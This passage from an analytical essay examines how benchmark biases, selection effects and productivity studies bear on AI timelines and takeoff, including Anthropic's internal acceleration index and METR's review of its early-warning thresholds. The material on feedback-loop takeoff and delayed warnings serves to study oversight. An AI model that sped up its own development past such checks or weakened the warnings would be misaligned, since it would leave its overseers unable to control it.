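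The tests may have different slopes, so the differences between these rates mean little. RLI's rate also includes the effect of the better working conditions. If those conditions alone would have raised the launch score from 2.5% to 5%, the rate would fall from 3.0 to 1.9, which is still close to the rate for Humanity's Last Exam.

This makes it unlikely that choosing questions that models fail accounts for most of the recent pace of progress. It is weaker evidence about acceleration, since neither test of paid work has a comparable record from before 2024. It also provides little evidence about absolute scores, which vary widely. In February 2026 the best scores were 74% on GDPval and 4% on RLI. The best score was 30% on APEX-Agents, a set of banking, consulting and legal tasks that Brand and Burnham describe as optimised to be hard for models. The kind of work evidently affected scores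 more than whether the builders had looked for tasks that models fail.

### Timing developers with and without AI

METR tried to measure directly whether AI makes people more productive, which a test score doesn't show. In its first trial, from February to June 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers chose 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. The developers took 19% longer with AI, although they believed it had made them about 20% faster.

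METR started a larger trial in August 2025, with more than 800 tasks from 57 developers, 10 of whom had taken part before. METR (2026) reports these results:

| Group | Change in time taken when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second trial, returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

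For the returning developers, this would mean that a job taking an hour without AI took about 71 minutes with it in the first trial and about 49 in the second. But both intervals in the second trial include no effect, and METR considers the estimates unreliable.

The main reason is that developers chose whether to take part and which tasks to submit. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and some developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

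Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take ten hours without AI. AI saves one hour on seven of them and eight hours on the other three, so it saves 31% of the total time. If the developer withholds those three from the trial, the measured saving is only 10%. If AI then improves and saves eight hours on five tasks and one hour on the other five, the true saving rises to 45%. But if the developer withholds the five tasks with the larger savings, the measured saving is still 10%.

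The developers in METR's trial keep filtering tasks as AI gets better, while the builders of an adversarial test filter them only once. Continued filtering can hide progress indefinitely, and it is why METR expects the problem to grow.

In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) looked for signs of this in the published data. AI saved about 6% of the time overall, but 12% on tasks where developers had predicted a large saving. The largest estimated benefit for a single developer was 25%. This suggests that developers can partly predict where AI will help, so AI would probably have saved more time on the tasks they held back than on those they submitted. The reanalysis can't measure the difference because the held-back tasks aren't in the data.

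Some of the problems don't point to an underestimate. Some developers worked on other things while an AI agent was running, which made their hours hard to record. Some said the quality of their work differed depending on whether AI was allowed. Others didn't finish tasks that they had to do without AI. METR still thinks it likely that AI helped developers more in early 2026 than a year before, based partly on conversations with participants, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change.

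### From more code to more software

Studies that record what people produce in their normal work avoid the choice of test tasks. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) combined records of more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub with data on their use of AI, and compared developers who adopted a tool with similar ones who hadn't. Autocomplete raised the number of commits, or saved changes to code, by 40%. Adding interactive agents brought the increase to 140%, and adding autonomous agents brought it to 180%.

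The effect on finished releases was only about 30%. Across four app marketplaces, the researchers found a moderate increase in new apps and no increase in total use. They attribute the difference to steps that still depend on people, and estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. This means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. If both count equally, a standard formula with that elasticity is

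output = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where A is the amount of AI-assisted coding and H is the amount of human work on everything else, both starting at 1. Raising A to 2.8, a 180% increase, raises output by 24%. Doubling A again to 5.6 raises it by only 26% in total, which is also the most that unlimited coding could achieve. The equal weights are only for illustration, but they show how a large improvement in AI could leave almost no trace in the number of releases.

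The estimate of 0.25 doesn't prove that people are the bottleneck, since many worthless commits would produce the same gap. Total app use is also a poor measure of value. People have limited time to spend on apps, so better apps may mostly replace others.

At one company, the extra code piled up at the review stage. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) follows the company before and after a "2x mandate", a push to double engineering output. Afterwards, pull requests (proposed changes to the shared code) written with AI contained about 56% more changed lines than others. They were just as likely to be accepted, but took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to acceptance. The share of all pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

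The equal acceptance rate suggests that the AI-written code wasn't much worse, but the standard for acceptance may have dropped, because the company relaxed its checks during the study and later began approving some changes automatically. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds a similar decline in review among AI-related projects on GitHub. By the end of the period it covers, 17% of pull requests showed traces of AI. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without such traces, and the rate for those with traces was typically about 8 percentage points lower. That gap disappears when results are weighted by contributor, so a few prolific users probably account for it.

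The results in security research are very different. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 major organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious software vulnerabilities in June 2026. That was more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, which can find such flaws by itself. Some of the increase may come from organisations searching harder after the announcement. Epoch also had a reason to look at this number, so it isn't a random sample of AI's effects. But flaws in widely used software are hard to fabricate, and earlier tools and people had missed these ones.

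### Exaggerated progress or slow adoption?

AI's measured effect on finished software is far smaller than the rise in benchmark scores. Either benchmarks exaggerate progress, or people and companies haven't yet made use of what models can do. The two explanations predict different results in several cases.

Slow adoption doesn't hold down scores on RLI and GDPval, because a model can attempt a floor plan without a company retraining staff or changing its procedures. If benchmarks greatly exaggerated the speed of progress, scores on these two tests should have risen much more slowly than scores on the others, and they didn't. That favours slow adoption as the reason output has grown less than scores. But slow adoption can't explain why Fable 5 fails 84% of RLI projects. Its work on those projects isn't good enough, and anyone who concluded from a 97.6% score on a mathematics test that AI could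 do most remote jobs would be badly wrong.

METR's first trial is also evidence that slow adoption is not the full explanation. Each developer worked alone on a familiar project, with no approval process during the task, yet AI slowed them down even though models already did well on coding tests. Inexperience with the tools may explain part of the slowdown. Another likely reason is that changes to a mature project have to meet standards that automatically scored tests don't measure. The tests therefore overstated how useful AI was for this work. The second trial suggests that AI has since become more useful, as the benchmarks would predict, but its results are too imprecise to show whether usefulness has risen as fast as benchmark scores.

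The results on coding output fit slow adoption better than they fit slow AI progress, because the gains are large where AI does the work and shrink where people take over. If AI had hardly improved, one would expect little change even where AI does the work. However, commits may have become less valuable as they became easier to make, which would weaken this explanation. Researchers could test this by following companies that remove the queue for human review. If releases then rise sharply without more faults, reviewers were the bottleneck. If releases stay flat, or faults rise with them, much of the extra code had little value.

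A trial with fixed tasks, which METR lists among its options, would separate the explanations more directly. Researchers would draw tasks at random from real projects before anyone tried them with AI, then time similar developers on them with an old model, a new model, and no AI. Developers couldn't withhold the tasks that AI does best, and company procedures wouldn't slow them down. If the new model had much higher benchmark scores but saved no more time than the old one, that would be strong evidence that the benchmarks had overstated its improvement for this kind of work.

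## How much do these biases change AI timelines and arguments about takeoff?

AI timelines are forecasts of when AI will reach some milestone, such as doing all of an AI researcher's work. Many forecasters start by extending a trend in benchmark scores or time horizons, so an error in the trend causes an error in the predicted date. Arguments about takeoff, a period in which AI capability rises much faster than before, depend more on whether the speed of progress is changing. Benchmarks measure changes in speed much less reliably than they measure which of two models is better.

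### Were past forecasts too high or too low?

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, ran a contest in which experienced forecasters at the company Hypermind predicted AI scores on several tests. The best score on MATH was then 6.9%. Its creators had found that accuracy rose very slowly as models got larger, and thought that substantial progress would need new algorithms. The forecasters expected 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025, which Steinhardt found surprisingly fast. The best score reached 50.3% in mid-2022. On MMLU, the forecasters expected about 57% in 2022, and models reached 68%.

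Both results were far outside the range the forecasters had thought likely. The contest's software sometimes limited how much uncertainty they could express. One participant thought this might explain the miss on MMLU, but was fairly sure it didn't explain the miss on MATH. A year later, the Hypermind forecast for MATH was reasonable, but the one for MMLU was badly wrong again.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies expert predictions, ran a larger tournament in 2022. Its superforecasters, people with strong records on other questions, gave AI an average 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it 8.6%. Models reached that standard in July 2025.

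More recent forecasts have been more accurate. Epoch AI found that the median forecasts in a survey about 2025 were basically right on two tests, fairly close on two others, and 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills. By contrast, "Humanity's Last Exam" said in early 2025 that models could plausibly exceed 50% on its test by the end of the year, but the best score without outside tools was still 44.4% in February 2026.

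| Test | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 52% in 2025 | 50.3% in mid-2022 |
| MMLU | About 57% in 2022 | 68% |
| Cybench | 62% in 2025 | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60% in 2025 | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% in 2025 | 40.7% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Over 50% "plausible" by end of 2025 | 44.4% in February 2026 |

The FrontierMath forecasters had an advantage over the MATH forecasters, who were extrapolating from the flat start of the curve. Around the time of the FrontierMath survey, OpenAI's o3 raised the best score from 2% to 24%, so progress on that benchmark was already past the flat stage.

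### Fast progress or easy tests?

A forecast can be too low because models improved faster than expected or because the test was easier than it looked. These explanations are hard to tell apart on MATH, where going from 6.9% to 50.3% raises the log-odds by 2.6. If the log-odds rise by 4 per unit of capability, that increase takes 0.65 units, and if they rise by 8, it takes 0.33. At 0.35 units a year, the pace that Ho and colleagues found before April 2024, the increase would take nearly two years in the first case and about 11 months in the second.

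So a forecaster who predicted AI progress exactly could still have missed the MATH result by nearly a year by misjudging only the slope.

Evidence from outside benchmarks helps a little. Nobody designs the Mathematical Olympiad around what AI can do, so the forecasters who gave AI low odds there probably did underestimate real progress. Revenue also lacks a benchmark's slope and ceiling. One experienced forecaster expected leading AI companies' annualised revenue to reach about $17 billion at the end of 2025, and the survey's organisers estimated that it actually reached about $30.5 billion. The organisers' starting figure may have been too low, which would make the forecast look worse than it was. However, an earlier analysis of AI questions on the forecasting site Metaculus found weak evidence that people had expected more progress than occurred.

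On balance, forecasters were much too cautious about language models in 2021 and 2022 and roughly right about 2025. That record doesn't justify moving every benchmark forecast earlier. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly that the field has too few resolved forecasts to judge anyone's calibration. Language models wrote most of the report's first draft.

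### From an error in speed to an error in the date

To illustrate how much a distorted trend could move a date, suppose the best model has a time horizon of 16 hours and the milestone is 167 hours, or about one working month. Getting there takes log₂(167/16) = 3.4 doublings. METR's estimated doubling time is 89 days for models since 2024 and about 196 days for models since 2019. The next table covers cases where some share of the difference between these two rates is an artefact of the tests. It also includes a milestone of 2,000 hours, about a working year, which is 7 doublings away.

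| Share of the speed-up that is an artefact | Doubling time | Wait for a working month | Wait for a working year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89 days | 10 months | 20 months |
| A quarter | 103 days | 11 months | 24 months |
| Half | 122 days | 14 months | 28 months |
| Three quarters | 151 days | 17 months | 35 months |
| All | 196 days | 22 months | 45 months |

The shares apply to doublings per day, so the half-artefact row uses the average of 1/89 and 1/196. If half the speed-up is an artefact, AI reaches the working-month milestone about four months later than the recent trend implies. That delay matters to a company planning its safety work, but a short timeline would still be short. Even if all the speed-up is an artefact, the delay is one year for the nearer milestone and two years for the further one.

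An error in level shifts the date of every milestone by the same amount. If the best model's true horizon is 8 hours instead of 16, both milestones need one more doubling, which takes three months at the recent pace. But errors in level can be much larger than a factor of two. METR's horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. If both horizons double equally fast, computer use is 16 to 19 months behind software at the recent pace and about three years behind at the older one. This gap probably matters more than the bend in 2024 for predicting when AI can do most office jobs.

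Forecasts are most sensitive to assumptions about acceleration. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, starting from 89 days, the time horizon reaches a working year after 15 months instead of 20. The whole infinite series of doublings would take 89/0.1 = 890 days, so the horizon would become infinite in under two and a half years. That isn't a literal forecast, but it shows how much forecasts depend on small changes in doubling time, and a few noisy time horizon estimates can't establish whether such changes are happening.

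Other disagreements can still outweigh these biases. Sarma and colleagues report that, in surveys of AI researchers, rewording a question can move the answer by 10 to 15 years, even when the definition of advanced AI stays the same. Researchers' median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, and for the full automation of labour it was 2116. A forecaster who relies on a time-horizon trend avoids some of this vagueness but has to decide which horizon counts as the milestone, and a mistake there is again an error in level.

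### Which bias does each side need?

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario of rapid automation, has long used METR's time horizons as an anchor for its forecasts. In November 2026 it also added METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic to its model. METR judged that progress was about twice as fast as before and that AI caused about 80% of the gain. According to a summary by Globaia, a site that charts AI trends, the project took this to mean that AI alone made progress 1.7 times as fast. That figure fits a calculation on a logarithmic scale, since 2^0.8 is 1.74.

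All six authors now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. They give AI a 35% to 65% chance of matching the best human experts at almost every cognitive task before 2028, if nobody deliberately slows down. Three months earlier, before a single new measurement changed their views, even the most bullish of them had given progress this fast less than a 4% chance. They describe the analysis as highly preliminary.

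AI Futures' conclusion depends on the speed-up being real and reasonably general. Writers at the publication Scheme suggest that it may have come from one larger training run, and that the lasting speed-up may be only 1.2 to 1.5 times. They would then expect superintelligence around 2030 instead of 2027. The forecast would also move later if the tests favoured subjects that models had recently mastered. Ceilings on test scores would strengthen AI Futures' case, because the newest models would be better than their scores indicate.

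Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* shows the same sensitivity in a more cautious forecaster's timeline. The author thought it very unlikely that AI made Anthropic's staff work four times as fast, and guessed about 1.55 times. If he believed the fourfold figure, he would expect AI progress to be 1.75 times as fast, and his median estimate of the time until AI can do all of a company's coding would fall from four years to about 1.3.

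AI Futures' figure of 1.7 is close to that 1.75. If the speed of progress rises as a fixed power of the speed of labour, 1.7 would require labour to be about 3.7 times as fast. Someone who accepted both METR's estimate and Redwood's conversion would therefore shorten their timelines by years. The conversion is a rough guess, but the example shows why the difference between 1.3 and 1.9 on a capability chart matters so much to people who forecast this way.

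Many slower forecasts don't depend on the tests being wrong. Some forecasters accept that time horizons began growing faster in 2024 but attribute this to a rapid increase in reinforcement learning, which companies could expand cheaply while it was a small part of their spending. These forecasters expect the old doubling time of about seven months to return once reinforcement learning uses a large share of companies' computing power. Two years of faster doubling would then have made each later milestone arrive earlier by a fixed amount, without changing the pace afterward.

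Sceptics such as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus mostly dispute what high scores mean. Marcus has long argued that language models don't generalise reliably beyond their training data. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* likewise objected in 2025 to treating METR's trend as a prediction of artificial general intelligence within five years. It pointed out that by 2018 models had outscored people on a reading comprehension test but were still useless for most tasks.

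This argument depends on tests overstating the level of ability, which the low scores on real freelance projects support. It doesn't depend on progress being slow. If useful work lags the tests by a constant factor, models still reach the milestone, but later. To justify a very long timeline, a sceptic also has to argue that the gap between tests and work keeps growing, or that models can't learn some necessary ability by current methods. Benchmarks that omit that ability can't show whether models can learn it.

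Revenue seems to avoid these selection problems, since customers don't choose what to buy in order to separate leading models. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd reports that leading companies' revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But he notes that OpenAI had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic about 10-fold, so total growth sped up partly because Anthropic became a larger share of the total.

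In an invented example, one company starts with revenue of 9 and grows 3.5-fold every year, while another starts at 1 and grows 10-fold. Their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third, although neither company's growth rate has changed. Any total that combines fast and slow growers can accelerate like this, including a frontier made up of several companies' models.

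### How Anthropic watches for acceleration

Anthropic uses its own version of the ECI to watch for AI that speeds up AI research. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of the company's evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview, explains the method. Anthropic estimates scores for about 300 models from hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and links these scores to Epoch's public data through a small number of shared results. It then fits two straight lines to the scores over time, which meet at a chosen earlier model, and divides the later slope by the earlier one.

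For Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, the result depended heavily on where the lines met:

| Model at which the trend bends | Points a year before | Points a year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.8 | 29.6 | 2.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

The earlier slope hardly changes, because many models determine it. The later slope in the last row covers only the 61 days between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, so if Mythos Preview's score were 3 points too high, the slope would be too high by 18 points a year. The same error would add about 8 points a year to a slope measured over the four and a half months from Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview. The ratio of 4.28 is therefore weak evidence of anything more than one unusually large step.

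The score of Mythos Preview was also uncertain, because most of Anthropic's benchmarks were easier than the level the model had reached, and different reasonable selections of benchmarks made the model look better or worse. Anthropic accepted that the trend had bent upwards but attributed this to advances by its human researchers. According to Redwood Research, Anthropic's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" was a doubling in the speed of progress. The measured ratio of slopes could be below, at or far above two, depending on which point is chosen as the bend. The ratio also cannot show whether AI caused the acceleration, which the threshold requires.

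*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* calculates that if the jump were the start of a new trend, with time horizons doubling every month, going from 16 hours to a working month would take less than four months. It cautions against putting much confidence in so little data, and notes that Mythos Preview may be an outlier or that Anthropic could easily have announced it earlier or later.

In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 set a new best score of 174 on Epoch's public index, according to Globaia. The best score has therefore risen by about 19 points a year since GPT-5, compared with 16 a year when measured only up to GPT-6 Astra. Part of the difference may come from rescaling, because the refitted index also lowers GPT-4 from about 126 to 122. One model has again changed the estimate noticeably, and we won't know whether the faster pace will last until later models are scored.

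### METR's investigation of Anthropic

METR's investigation, by Tom Cunningham and three colleagues, gave outsiders their first detailed look at these internal scores. The team interviewed about 15 key staff and saw data on training, computing power and unreleased models. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

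The measured trend rose from about 15 to 29 points a year. METR ruled out faster growth in training computation as the cause. It attributes most of the current speed-up to AI, though it thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025. The company's staff mostly use AI as an assistant, and METR found few signs that AI had done important research entirely by itself.

The estimate of 1.9 is sensitive to which models the trend includes. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart without the mid-sized Sonnet models and allowed both a jump at Mythos and a change in slope:

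| Treatment of the scores | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, including the newest internal ones | 1.9 |
| Anthropic's models, without the newest internal ones | About 1.7 |
| A jump at Mythos, followed by a new slope | 1.63 |
| Other companies' models added | 1.4 |

The interpretation of the last row depends on selection. According to Globaia, METR thinks 1.4 may be closer to the truth if Anthropic was behind the frontier in 2025 and was catching up. But if other companies had tuned their earlier models more closely to these benchmarks, those models' inflated scores would make the trend start too high, and 1.4 would understate the speed-up. Running the old models on tests that no company had prepared for could help to decide between these explanations.

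The blogger nostalgebraist offers a simpler explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. He argues that progress at the frontier sped up in 2024 because OpenAI's did, and that Anthropic's models showed no similar change until late 2025. On this view, each company's progress sped up once, by a factor of about two. Coding agents weren't good enough in 2024 to explain OpenAI's speed-up, so he suggests that Anthropic's may also have come from large-scale training of reasoning models, which arrived later at Anthropic.

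This fits the public scores well and is partly consistent with METR's view that other causes mattered in late 2025. It doesn't explain why AI assistance would contribute so little now, when Anthropic uses it so heavily. However, the direct evidence on that contribution is hard to interpret. Users of Anthropic's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, according to The Indian Express, but people have misjudged this before. In METR's first trial, developers believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

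Anthropic also reports that its typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that standard economic models still imply that coding agents more than doubled researchers' output. He has to assume that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagree with him.

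METR says it might be overstating the acceleration because the index concentrates on tasks with checkable answers, because people and other factors besides AI drove the progress, or because Anthropic's earlier growth was unusually slow. It might also be understating the acceleration, because some growth rates have risen further recently and because scores have sometimes grown more slowly than AI's real-world effects. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish agrees with many of METR's conclusions but says it is hard to know exactly how much AI is speeding up the company's research. He defends the redactions by saying the details could help other developers go faster. His full response appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

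### A jump or a feedback loop?

A company that has doubled its pace once makes what used to be two years of progress each year. If better AI also speeds up the research that produces the next AI, the pace keeps rising. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) notes that some economic models predict many years of progress in a few months once AI automates AI research. METR's figures from Anthropic are consistent with either a one-time speedup or the early part of this feedback loop.

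A simple calculation shows why a biased estimate matters more if there is a loop. Let s be today's pace, where 1 is the old pace, and suppose that the pace doubles whenever AI makes another G years' worth of progress at the old pace. After t years, total progress in old years is

−G × log₂(1 − s × t × ln 2 / G)

The table gives progress over one year, starting from either METR's central estimate or the lower one that includes other companies' models.

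| Progress needed to double the pace (G) | Starting pace 1.4 | Starting pace 2.0 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 1.4 years | 2.0 years | 0.6 years |
| 4 years | 1.6 years | 2.5 years | 0.9 years |
| 2 years | 1.9 years | 3.4 years | 1.5 years |
| 1.6 years | 2.2 years | 4.6 years | 2.4 years |

Without feedback, choosing the wrong estimate throws off the forecast by about seven months of progress over the year. With the strongest feedback in the table, the error is four times as large. The formula is too simple for real forecasting because it leaves out diminishing returns and limits on computing power. In the bottom row, with a starting pace of 2.0, it predicts infinite progress after about 14 months. But AI Futures' more detailed model gives a similar range for 2027, with two years of progress if the present pace holds and four to five if there is a feedback loop.

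METR saw no clear bottleneck in algorithms, data or computing power that would stop progress within 12 months. It isn't confident in this judgement, because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more. Anthropic's redactions also prevent outsiders from checking the judgement. It is still more relevant to takeoff than the slope of any index, because past scores don't show whether the next round of research will be harder.

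### False alarms and late warnings

If a company's tests lean towards mathematics and coding, its index can overstate how much general progress has sped up and raise a false alarm. In the earlier invented example of knowledge and reasoning tests, the tilt made a speed-up of 50% look like 80%. If Anthropic's index leaned as heavily, a measured ratio of 1.9 would correspond to about 1.6 for a balanced mix of abilities. But mathematics and coding are also the most useful subjects for AI research, so an index that exaggerates the general speed-up could still be a reasonable guide to the risk of a feedback loop.

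Saturated tests are more likely to delay a warning. Suppose progress doubles from 15 to 30 points a year. After three months, the best model is less than 4 points above the old trend, which is within the uncertainty of a score near the top of a hard test. After six months it is 7.5 points above, but by then the company has made as much progress as it used to make in a year. A company that replaces its saturated tests with a staff survey may not get an earlier warning. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 argument that such risks were low and found the conclusion inadequately supported. It criticised the survey's small sample and framing, and said the argument did not account for the chance that research could speed up a lot before AI fully automated it.

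METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) suggests that a warning may already have come late. METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models was low on 15 July, but thinks those models may plausibly have crossed the company's early-warning threshold by then. METR published this on 5 November, nearly four months later. If progress is now twice as fast, that delay is equivalent to more than seven months at the old pace, and an early warning that late loses much of its value. The investigation took 11 weeks, so saturated tests didn't necessarily cause the delay.

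The amount of evidence needed to justify action depends on how harmful a late warning would be compared with a false alarm. If a late warning is five times as harmful, it makes sense to act whenever the chance of a real acceleration exceeds 1/(1 + 5), or about 17%. An alarm that is right 23% of the time, as in the earlier calculation based on simulated tests, would pass that threshold. Commissioning an outside investigation needs less evidence than a long pause in development, because it would do less harm if the alarm were false.

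Sarma and colleagues recommend triggers that don't depend on the slope of a trend, such as AI completing software projects that take several weeks on its own, or automating most of the work in more than half of AI research. Anthropic already publishes a similar measure. Globaia reports that the company divides the work of building its models into 378 kinds of task and rates how much of each Claude does. The share that Claude leads, with a person approving the result, rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

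New benchmarks can't bias this measure, but its ratings are subjective and Claude helps to produce them. These ratings were identical to staff ratings 59% of the time, while two staff members gave the same task identical ratings only 35% of the time. A rising share also doesn't prove research is going faster, because people may delegate work without saving much time.

The next year of scores should make it easier to tell a jump from a loop. If Anthropic's present pace holds, its best model will gain about 29 points on the company's index. If AI Futures' model of a loop is right, the gain would be 60 to 75 points, equal to four to five years of progress at the old pace of 15 points a year. A tilt in the tests probably wouldn't hide a difference that large, but a ceiling could, unless Anthropic has tests hard enough to measure models that far beyond its current best.
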